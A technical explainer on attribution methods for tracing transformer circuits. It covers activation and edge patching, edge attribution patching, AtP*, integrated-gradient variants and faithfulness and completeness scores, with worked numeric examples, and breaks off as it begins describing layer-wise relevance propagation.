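# Attribution methods for tracing transformer circuits, and how they are validated

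## What a transformer circuit is and what tracing tries to measure

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a number called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Training, rather than a human designer, produced the steps that turn the text into logits. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those steps are.

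A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) treat the network as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$ of units and weighted connections. They define a circuit as a graph $C = (V_C, E_C)$, with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$, that carries out one coherent computation.

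Circuit tracing is the search for that subgraph. Attribution methods score every node or edge by its contribution to one output, then keep those with the highest scores. What the score should measure depends on the architecture and on a family of experiments in which researchers overwrite parts of a running model.

### The transformer as a running sum

In a decoder-only transformer, the kind that the GPT and Llama models use, every token position has a vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding $e$, and each layer $i$ adds two things to it, the output of an attention block and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

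$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(i)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e$$

The residual stream does no processing of its own, because it is just a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its several heads computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at this and every earlier position. The head scores the query against each key and applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights. Its output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. In the usual textbook description, the results of all heads are stacked and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which gives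 the same result as a sum of separate head outputs, so a single head can be a node.

The MLP works on each position separately. Llama and many other recent models use a gated version with three weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{mlp}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The gate and up projections each turn the stream vector into a longer vector. The model applies SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function, to the gate projection's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up projection's output. Each entry of the product is the activation of one neuron. The down projection then brings the product back to the width of the stream. GPT-2, the older model on which much circuit research began, has no up projection and skips this multiplication.

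A normalisation step rescales the stream before each block and again before the logits. RMSNorm, the common variant, divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector, then applies learned weights. The divisor depends on every term in the sum, so the terms are not quite independent when they reach a component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the step is linear if the divisor is held constant. Tracing methods differ mainly in how they treat this divisor and the three other nonlinear operations: the softmax, the SiLU and the products.

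The sum also lets us define an edge between two layers. In a transformer, the input to layer 9 still contains the output of layer 3 as one term, so a well-defined quantity passes directly between them. In a plain layered network, layers 4 to 8 would have transformed that output first. Elhage and colleagues describe such a direct connection by "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. The model never computes this connection separately, but researchers can draw it because the layer outputs are added together, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

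The resulting graph is dense, with an edge into each node from every earlier one. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. The total, 32,491, is close to the figure of about 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues use.

### What counts as a node

Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. Nodes can be whole attention heads and MLPs, which make a small, coarse graph, or individual neurons. Researchers can also replace the model's own units with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that reconstructs an activation vector from a few active features out of a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. A transcoder uses the same kind of features to imitate an MLP's mapping from input to output. An error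 node holds the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce.

The counts below are arithmetic from the published dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model with 32 layers, for one token position.

| Node | Number |
|---|---|
| Whole MLPs | 32 |
| Attention heads | 1,024 |
| MLP neurons | 458,752 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features on MLP outputs, at 8 times the stream's width | 1,048,576 |
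| Transcoder features | depends on the width chosen in training |

A fine-grained circuit usually counts the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A twelve-token prompt therefore multiplies these numbers by twelve. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

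### The indirect-object task and its metric

A circuit explains a behaviour, and experiments measure that behaviour as a single number. The most studied behaviour is indirect-object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. For the prompt "After Anna and Mark left the station, Mark handed the ticket to", the natural continuation is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. The metric $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Anna" minus "Mark".

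Because the softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiation, $e^m$ is the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49% because other continuations also received some. The logit difference is not affected by these other continuations, or by any component that raises both names' logits equally.

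Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass that signal to the last position, where it lowers the attention on the repeated name. "Name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads instead reduce the margin.

The experiments also need a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed one with a different right answer. Replacing the second "Mark" with "Anna" gives "After Anna and Mark left the station, Anna handed the ticket to", where the answer is "Mark". The sentence structure stays the same and the tokens line up, so the two runs differ mainly in what the task depends on. Wang and colleagues used a looser contrast, prompts with three unrelated names and no right answer. The choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability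 methods, point out that swapping in a random name changes the question to why the model prefers the right name to a random one.

### Patching a node and patching an edge

Activation patching starts with a run on the counterfactual prompt $x'$, in which the researcher stores every activation. In a second run, on the original prompt $x$, the researcher overwrites the activation $a_u$ of one node $u$ with its stored value, lets the model recompute everything after it, and reads off the metric. The change is the total effect of the node:

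$$\text{effect}(u) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_u = a_u(x'))\big) - m(x)$$

The "do" notation comes from the theory of causality and marks a value that the experimenter imposes.

Patching an edge from $u$ to a later node $v$ changes only what $v$ receives from $u$. Since the input of $v$ is a sum, the researcher subtracts $a_u(x)$ from it and adds $a_u(x')$, while every other node still receives the original value. The model then recomputes $v$ and everything after it. The change in the metric measures how much the direct connection from $u$ to $v$ matters to the answer, excluding paths from $u$ to $v$ through nodes in between.

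The following logits are invented, to show the bookkeeping for two heads, A and a later head B.

| Run | Anna | Mark | $m$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 | |
| Counterfactual prompt | 11.6 | 14.6 | −3.0 | |
| Original, head A patched | 14.2 | 11.9 | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Original, only the edge from A to the logits patched | 14.7 | 11.7 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Original, only the edge from A to B's query patched | 14.5 | 11.6 | 2.9 | −0.6 |

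Head A has a total effect of −1.2. Its direct effect on the logits is −0.5, and its effect through changing where head B attends is −0.6. These two edges account for −1.1. The remaining −0.1 comes from other paths and from the model's nonlinearity, which means that separate effects need not add up to the total.

A total effect also includes how the rest of the model compensates. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started moving the name to the output. A small patching effect therefore does not prove that a component contributed nothing in the ordinary run. Some researchers patch in the reverse direction, from the original run into the counterfactual one, which can give a different answer. If either of two heads is enough to supply the name, overwriting one in the original run changes nothing, but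 restoring one in the counterfactual run brings the name back.

### The price of exact measurement

Exact edge patching requires a separate forward pass for each edge. For GPT-2 Small, that is about 32,000 passes per pair of prompts, which is slow but possible. Llama 3.1 8B has about $10^{11}$ possible edges between neurons in different layers at a single token position. At a thousand passes per second, one prompt would take more than three years. Mueller and colleagues used heads and MLPs as nodes and ran exact edge patching on GPT-2 Small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, but still found it intractable for larger models.

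In early circuit work, Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand with path patching, which overwrites a node's value only along selected paths. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC works backward from the output to the input, replacing each edge's value in turn with its counterfactual value, and deletes the edge if this increases the difference between the subgraph's predictions and the full model's by less than a set threshold. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small.

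ACDC still needs one forward pass per candidate edge, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Gradient-based methods can estimate the effect of every edge in the graph with only two forward passes and one backward pass, but they treat a nonlinear model as if it were linear.

### Testing a whole circuit

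Once a method has selected a circuit, researchers test it by removing the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour remains. "Removing" has at least three meanings in this literature.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets an activation to zero. But zero has no special status inside a network, and later components may rely on a node's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which removes what varies across the dataset and preserves what is constant. If every prompt contains a name, for example, a head that encodes both the presence of a name and the fact that it is "Anna" loses only the second piece of information. Counterfactual ablation, which many papers call resample ablation, inserts the activation from the counterfactual run. The model really produces this value,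 and the substitution removes only the information that distinguishes the two prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that a circuit's score depends heavily on such choices.

Write $m(C)$ for the metric when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, $m(\bar C)$ for the metric when the circuit itself is ablated, $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every component ablated, each averaged over a set of prompts. The two standard scores are then

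$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness, despite the name, is 0. In the invented example, counterfactual ablation of the whole model reproduces the counterfactual run, so $m(\varnothing) = -3.0$ and the denominator is 6.5. A circuit that reaches 2.85 on its own has a faithfulness of 5.85/6.5, or 0.90. If ablating that circuit leaves the metric at −2.35, the completeness is 0.10. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit omits heads that work against the right answer, and a circuit that scores 1.3 then describes the model no better than one that scores 0.7.

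The second score, completeness, is needed because models can contain redundant mechanisms. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit with only one copy has perfect faithfulness, but ablating that circuit leaves the behaviour unchanged, so its completeness is 1, the worst result.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed both criteria, defined them differently. They measured faithfulness as the gap in performance between the model and the circuit. For the indirect-object circuit, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. Their completeness criterion was far more demanding than today's ratio, which checks only the removal of the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues required the circuit and model to stay close after the removal of *any* subset of the circuit's nodes. Removing random subsets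 produced no large gap, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, so the circuit failed the completeness criterion.

Both scores are trivially perfect for the entire model, so they mean little without the circuit's size. To compare circuits made of different units, Mueller and colleagues convert all units to edges. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, and one dimension of a node's output vector counts as the corresponding fraction of each edge.

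### Accurate scores and good circuits

An attribution method can be checked in two ways. The first is patching agreement, which is how well its scores match the effects that activation patching measures for each edge. The second is whether the circuit built from the highest-scoring edges reproduces the behaviour, which faithfulness and completeness measure. Success on the first check does not guarantee success on the second, because patching changes one edge at a time, whereas a test of the circuit ablates thousands of edges together. In the model with two redundant copies, every single-edge patch may show no effect. A method that reported those zeros would agree perfectly with patching but would give no grounds for including either copy in the circuit.

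Results from Mueller and colleagues support the same conclusion. They ranked edges by exact patching, built circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, and computed the average distance of the circuits' faithfulness from 1, so 0 is the best score. On the indirect-object task, exact patching scored 0.02 for GPT-2 Small, about as good as any method. For Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, compared with 0.72 for random circuits and 0.02 for a gradient-based approximation. Part of the failure may be due to sample size, since exact patching took so long to run that they had to use fewer examples for it. A more fundamental reason they give is that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. A method that learns which edges to keep by training a mask over all of them, without estimating any single edge's effect, scored 0.03 on both models.

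## Estimating the effect of an edge from gradients

The gradient of a number is the list of its slopes, one for each quantity it depends on. Training a neural network requires the gradient of its error with respect to every weight, which backpropagation computes by working backward from the output through every intermediate activation. A single backward pass that starts from the metric instead of the error gives the slope of the metric with respect to every activation in the model.

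Attribution patching estimates what activation patching would measure by multiplying gradients by the differences in activations between two runs. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to generate hypotheses, which researchers then check with slower experiments.

### From a patch to a slope

For a node $u$, let $f(a)$ be the metric on the original prompt $x$ when the researcher overwrites the activation of $u$ with the value $a$. Activation patching measures $f(a_u(x')) - f(a_u(x))$. Write $\Delta_u = a_u(x') - a_u(x)$ for the change in activation. A Taylor expansion around the original activation gives

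$$f(a_u(x) + \Delta_u) = f(a_u(x)) + \Delta_u^\top \nabla f + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_u^\top H\, \Delta_u + \dots$$

where $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}}(u) = \Delta_u^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_u}\right|_{x}$$

The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. The gradient combines all paths from $u$ to the output, so the formula estimates the total effect.

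The researcher takes the gradient on the run whose activations are overwritten, which here is the original run. Nanda instead patches original activations into the counterfactual run, so he takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt. The two directions give very different estimates when the function is strongly curved.

The choice of metric also affects the estimate's accuracy. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, so a linear estimate works better for a difference of logits than for a difference of probabilities.

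### Edge attribution patching

Nanda pointed out that the same calculation works for any pair of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a way of finding circuits, edge attribution patching (EAP). Since the input of $v$, written $z_v$, is a sum, a change in what $v$ receives from $u$ changes $z_v$ by the same amount. The slope of the metric with respect to the edge is therefore the slope with respect to $z_v$:

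$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \Delta_u^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_v}\right|_{x}$$

All edges out of $u$ share the vector $\Delta_u$, and all edges into $v$ share one gradient vector. The algorithm needs only these stored vectors:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of every node.
2. Run it on the original prompt, store the outputs again and compute the metric.
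3. Backpropagate from the metric and store the gradient at the input of every node.
4. For each edge, multiply the upstream node's change by the downstream gradient, entry by entry, and add up the products.
5. Average the scores over many prompt pairs.
6. Rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$ as the circuit.

Steps 1 to 3 take two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads, patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many.

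A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic and the error. Suppose node $v$ multiplies the two entries of its input $z$, and the metric is their product, $m = z_1 z_2$. On the original prompt, node $u$ outputs $(1.5, 2)$ and node $w$ outputs $(0.5, 1)$. These sum to the input $(2, 3)$, so the metric is 6 and its gradient with respect to the input is $(3, 2)$. On the counterfactual prompt, $u$ outputs $(0.5, 2.5)$ and $w$ outputs $(0.5, 0)$.

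| Patched | Change in $v$'s input | EAP estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u \to v$ | $(-1, 0.5)$ | $3(-1) + 2(0.5) = -2$ | $1 \times 3.5 - 6 = -2.5$ |
| $w \to v$ | $(0, -1)$ | $3(0) + 2(-1) = -2$ | $2 \times 2 - 6 = -2$ |
| Both edges | $(-1, -0.5)$ | $-4$ | $1 \times 2.5 - 6 = -3.5$ |

The estimate for $w$ is exact because only one factor of the product changes. The estimate for $u$ is off by the product of the two changes, $(-1)(0.5) = -0.5$. This is the second-order term that the method drops.

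Linear scores also sum in a way that exact effects do not, because by the chain rule the scores of all edges out of a node add up to the node's own attribution score. In the earlier example with heads A and B, nonlinearity accounted for part of the unexplained $-0.1$. With EAP, any remainder would come from other edges, because the method ignores interactions.

### The 2023 comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks, using circuits that earlier researchers had found as the correct answers: indirect-object identification, comparing years, and completing the documentation of a Python function. As the threshold for keeping an edge falls, a method recovers more of the reference edges but also admits more wrong ones. They plotted the share of reference edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly kept. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and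 0.5 for guessing. EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the intact model's.

EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

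ACDC measures effects by patching, while EAP only approximates them, so Syed and colleagues checked whether EAP succeeded because its approximation was very accurate. They found that this was not the reason. On the Python task, whose model was small enough for exact patching, the squared correlation $R^2$ between the approximate and exact edge scores was 0.27, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531. They concluded that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

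The two numbers do not establish a twofold bias, though. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the standard deviations are nearly equal. The weak correlation alone is therefore enough to produce a slope of about one half.

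Individual outliers give better evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one badly estimated edge from its original to its counterfactual value and recorded the metric along the way. The metric rose more and more slowly, tracing a concave curve. A concave curve lies below its tangent, and EAP follows the tangent at the starting point, so it overestimated the increase. For a decrease, the same curvature would make EAP underestimate the effect. Two other outliers showed the same pattern. Syed and colleagues connect the problem with edges that start at the embeddings, since a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

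A ranking can still be useful when the scores are inaccurate, if the important edges rank near the top. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the reference circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. On the Python task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave a better result than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this combination. But their main comparison depends on circuits that people found by hand, which they acknowledge are imperfect.

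### Where the linear estimate fails

Nanda compared attribution with exact patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The attribution estimates were good for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns of heads, and for most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP.

Normalisation explains much of the failure on the residual stream. Scaling a vector does not change its normalised version, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. A single head's output is usually almost perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so this hardly matters for a head. Replacing the whole stream also changes the vector along its own direction, and the linear estimate ignores that part of the change. Nanda suggests treating the normalisation divisor as a constant. For the first MLP, he suspects the output works like an extended embedding. With only about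 50,000 possible tokens, there may be no meaningful path between one token's value and another's.

The error in the linear approximation is occasionally helpful. Patching a name mover head can have almost no actual effect because backup heads compensate for it. This compensation depends on nonlinear changes in attention, which the gradient at the starting point captures badly, so attribution patching can still give the patched head a large score.

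Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied the errors systematically. They recommend ranking nodes by attribution score and then patching them exactly, starting with the highest score. An unimportant node with a high score wastes one forward pass, but an important node with a score near zero, a false negative, is missed unless every node is patched. Patching every node is impractical in a large language model such as Chinchilla 70B, which has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues traced the false negatives to two causes and added a repair for each, which produced the method AtP\*.

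The first cause is saturated attention. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of the query–key score, and a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 6 on the original prompt and $-2$ after patching. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of $-0.88$. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is $-0.02$, more than forty times too small.

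Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the softmax exactly. They insert the counterfactual query or key, recalculate the attention weights, and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights. They use a linear approximation only for the part of the model after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

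The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a node's direct effect on the metric is $-1.00$ and its indirect effect, through later layers, is $+0.90$, so the total is $-0.10$. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too high, at $+0.99$, the estimated total is $-0.01$, a tenth of the true value, and the node looks almost irrelevant.

GradDrop, the repair, breaks up such coincidences. For each of the model's $L$ layers in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer to zero and recalculates every node's score. It then combines the absolute values:

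$$\hat{c}(u) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| \widehat{\text{effect}}_{\ell}(u) \right|$$

where $\widehat{\text{effect}}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. Dividing by $L-1$ instead of $L$ compensates for the case in which the blocked layer is the node's own. The price is $L$ additional backward passes.

If cancellation is the cause, the affected nodes should have direct effects much larger than their total effects. For the three neurons that GradDrop corrected most, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for nodes that have any direct effect. The first two neurons fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation there would have to be between indirect paths.

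Kramár and colleagues patched every node exactly in open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and counted the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the nodes with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer passes than alternatives such as patching random groups of nodes, and AtP\* improved on it. The false negatives were a small minority of the important nodes.

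GradDrop was less useful in averages over many prompts, because the cancellations differ from prompt to prompt. The AtP\* paper therefore recommends the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair and, for a set of prompts, the attention correction for attention nodes and plain AtP for neurons.

None of these fixes guarantees that every important node is found, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-scoring nodes. They compare the subsets that contain a given node with those that do not, which gives a statistical upper bound on the node's effect if effects are approximately additive. Their evaluation tests how well nodes are ranked by effect. It does not test edges or the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes.

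### Saturation and the averaged gradient

A simpler example shows both the problem of saturation and another remedy. Let a single activation $u$ determine the metric by

$$m(u) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - u)$$

The function rises with slope 1 until $u = 1$ and is flat after that. If $u$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of $-1$. The gradient at $u = 2$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates 0. In the reverse direction, the gradient at $u = 0$ is 1 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimate is $+2$, twice the true effect of $+1$.

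Averaging the gradient over the whole path solves the problem. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of $-2$ gives $-1$, the exact answer. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope times the distance equals the total change for any metric that is smooth apart from such kinks.

Integrated gradients, a 2017 technique for attributing a network's output to its inputs, is based on this fact. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted it to edges and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in $n$ steps. With $e$ for the original embeddings and $e'$ for the counterfactual ones, the blended input at step $k$ is $e_k = e' + \frac{k}{n}(e - e')$. The model runs forward and backward on each blend, and the score uses the average gradient:

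$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = \Delta_u^\top \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_v}\right|_{e_k}$$

With $n = 1$, the only input is the original prompt and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $n = 5$, which takes about five times as much compute as EAP. In the example above, five steps place $u$ at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average slope is 0.4, so the estimate is $-0.8$. This is close to the exact value, but a finite number of steps does not guarantee a close estimate. The blends also make the KL divergence usable, because its gradient on a blended input is generally not zero.

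### Three versions of integrated gradients for internal nodes

The original technique satisfies two requirements when it attributes an output to inputs. Conservation requires the scores to add up to the total change in the output. Sensitivity, which follows from conservation, requires that if the two inputs differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Arora and colleagues explain that researchers have extended the technique to internal nodes in several ways that need not satisfy either requirement.

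Let $y_k$ be the node's activation on the blended input $e_k$, and $g_k$ the gradient of the metric with respect to it there. Conductance, which Arora and colleagues consider the most principled extension, multiplies each gradient by the node's change during that step:

$$\text{conductance} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k^\top (y_{k-1} - y_k)$$

EAP-IG over inputs follows the same path but averages the gradients before multiplying by the total change, $y_0 - y_n$. The two agree if the node's activation changes by the same amount at every step. The third version, integrated gradients over activations, keeps the original prompt and moves the node's activation in a straight line between its two values.

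Another small example shows how they differ. The input is a single number $t$, which is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. A node computes $y = t^2$, and the metric is $y^2$. Patching the node changes the metric from 1 to 0. The scores below are the limits as the number of steps goes to infinity.

| Method | What moves along the path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | nothing; one replacement | $-1$ |
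| Attribution patching | nothing; one gradient at the original prompt | $-2$ |
| Conductance | the input | $-1$ |
| EAP-IG over inputs | the input | $-2/3$ |
| Integrated gradients over activations | the node's activation | $-1$ |

EAP-IG is wrong here because the node's activation changes slowly at first, when the gradient is small, and quickly later, when the gradient is large. A simple average over the input steps therefore gives too much weight to the small gradients, and conservation fails even with infinitely many steps.

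Conductance satisfies conservation across any layer through which all information must pass. But it is computed by moving the whole input along a path, so it does not generally equal the effect of patching one node. A node that starts and ends at the same value has no patching effect, but it can have a nonzero conductance if its value changes in between.

Moving one activation alone recovers the exact patching effect in the limit of many steps, but it requires a separate series of runs for each node, which the gradient estimate was meant to avoid. The version over activations, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead moves all the nodes in one part of a layer together, then repeats the process for the next part. The scores within each part add up to the effect of patching that whole part. Scores from different layers need not add up in this way, and deeper models require more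 computation.

### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching on GPT-2 Small. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They started each circuit at the logits and repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit. Unlike taking the highest-scoring edges from the whole graph, this avoids including nodes whose output has no path to the logits. They then removed any remaining dead ends and measured faithfulness with counterfactual ablation.

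| Task | Example and expected answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | repeated and single names; the single name | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; exact patching quickly exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that"; "she" | both exceed 0.8 but trail exact patching up to 500 edges |
| Comparing years | a war that began in 1741; an end year above 41 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
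| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of"; "Albania" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet"; "are" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges; the other methods do not |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other"; "gems" | at 2,000 edges EAP reaches about half; EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because it scored the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. As a result, many heads in the circuit had no inputs of their own and received only counterfactual activations. At 100 and 200 edges, removing dead ends left the circuit empty.

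A better approximation of patching is only part of the explanation. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact edge effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of the full list of edges was closer to the ranking from exact patching. EAP-IG's ranking was closer mainly among the top 50 or so edges. Accuracy there matters more because most of the 32,000 edges have little effect.

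The details of the path also seem to matter less than the theory suggests. Circuits found with three steps were about as faithful as those found with fifty, although integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 steps to approximate its integral well. Hanna and colleagues suggest this may be because the original and counterfactual prompts are so similar that their activations are close together. They also tried averaging only the gradients at the two prompts, with no blended inputs. EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject–verb agreement.

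The slower variant over activations did about as well as EAP-IG. Another variant, from code released by Miller and colleagues, interpolates all node outputs at once and did worse on every task except indirect-object identification.

In tests on GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which used 100 examples per task and no exact patching, EAP-IG also did better wherever there was a visible difference. But in the benchmark scores that Arora and colleagues report for Llama 3.1, plain EAP does slightly better on average.

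### Why overlap is a poor test

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well its circuits matched circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues argue that such a match is too weak a test of whether a circuit works. On the indirect-object task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0. The corresponding circuit for comparing years reached 51%.

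On subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits with about 250 or more edges overlapped more with the exact-patching circuits than EAP-IG circuits did. They were still much less faithful than the EAP-IG circuits because they lacked the edge into the first MLP. An overlap score gives that edge the same weight as each of the hundreds of others, even though losing it can disable the whole circuit.

Overlap has the same weakness as a measure of whether two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues added three closely related tasks to the original six and ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The correlation between node overlap and faithfulness was 0.86 across all pairs, but much of that comes from pairs with almost no overlap or a great deal of it.

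The capital–country and category circuits had an intermediate overlap of 0.58, measured as shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The overlap measure cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. Hanna and colleagues also tried an asymmetrical measure, the share of one circuit's nodes or edges contained in the other, but it overstated the similarity of other pairs.

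Comparing a circuit with a reference circuit may still reveal missing components that a faithfulness score does not. On the category task, EAP-IG with the KL divergence produced a more faithful circuit than exact patching did, but Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have omitted components that work against the right answer. Comparison with a reliable manual circuit would expose the omission, but they doubt that existing manual circuits are reliable enough.

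Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied EAP-IG to models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, alongside relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. By Hanna and colleagues' argument, this disagreement alone does not show which method's circuits are better, and we would need to test their faithfulness to find out.

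## Relevance propagation and relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a backward signal from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for convolutional networks, and other researchers later extended it to transformers.

A gradient is a slope, whereas LRP divides up the metric's present value. The algorithm starts at the output with a relevance equal to the metric, then works backward, splitting each node's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If no step creates or destroys relevance, every layer has the same total:

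$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = m$$

This is the same conservation requirement, but here the scores must add up to the metric's value on a single prompt rather than its change between two prompts.

### The epsilon rule

A neuron in a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ from input activations $a_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and a constant bias $b_j$. The epsilon rule gives each input its proportional share:

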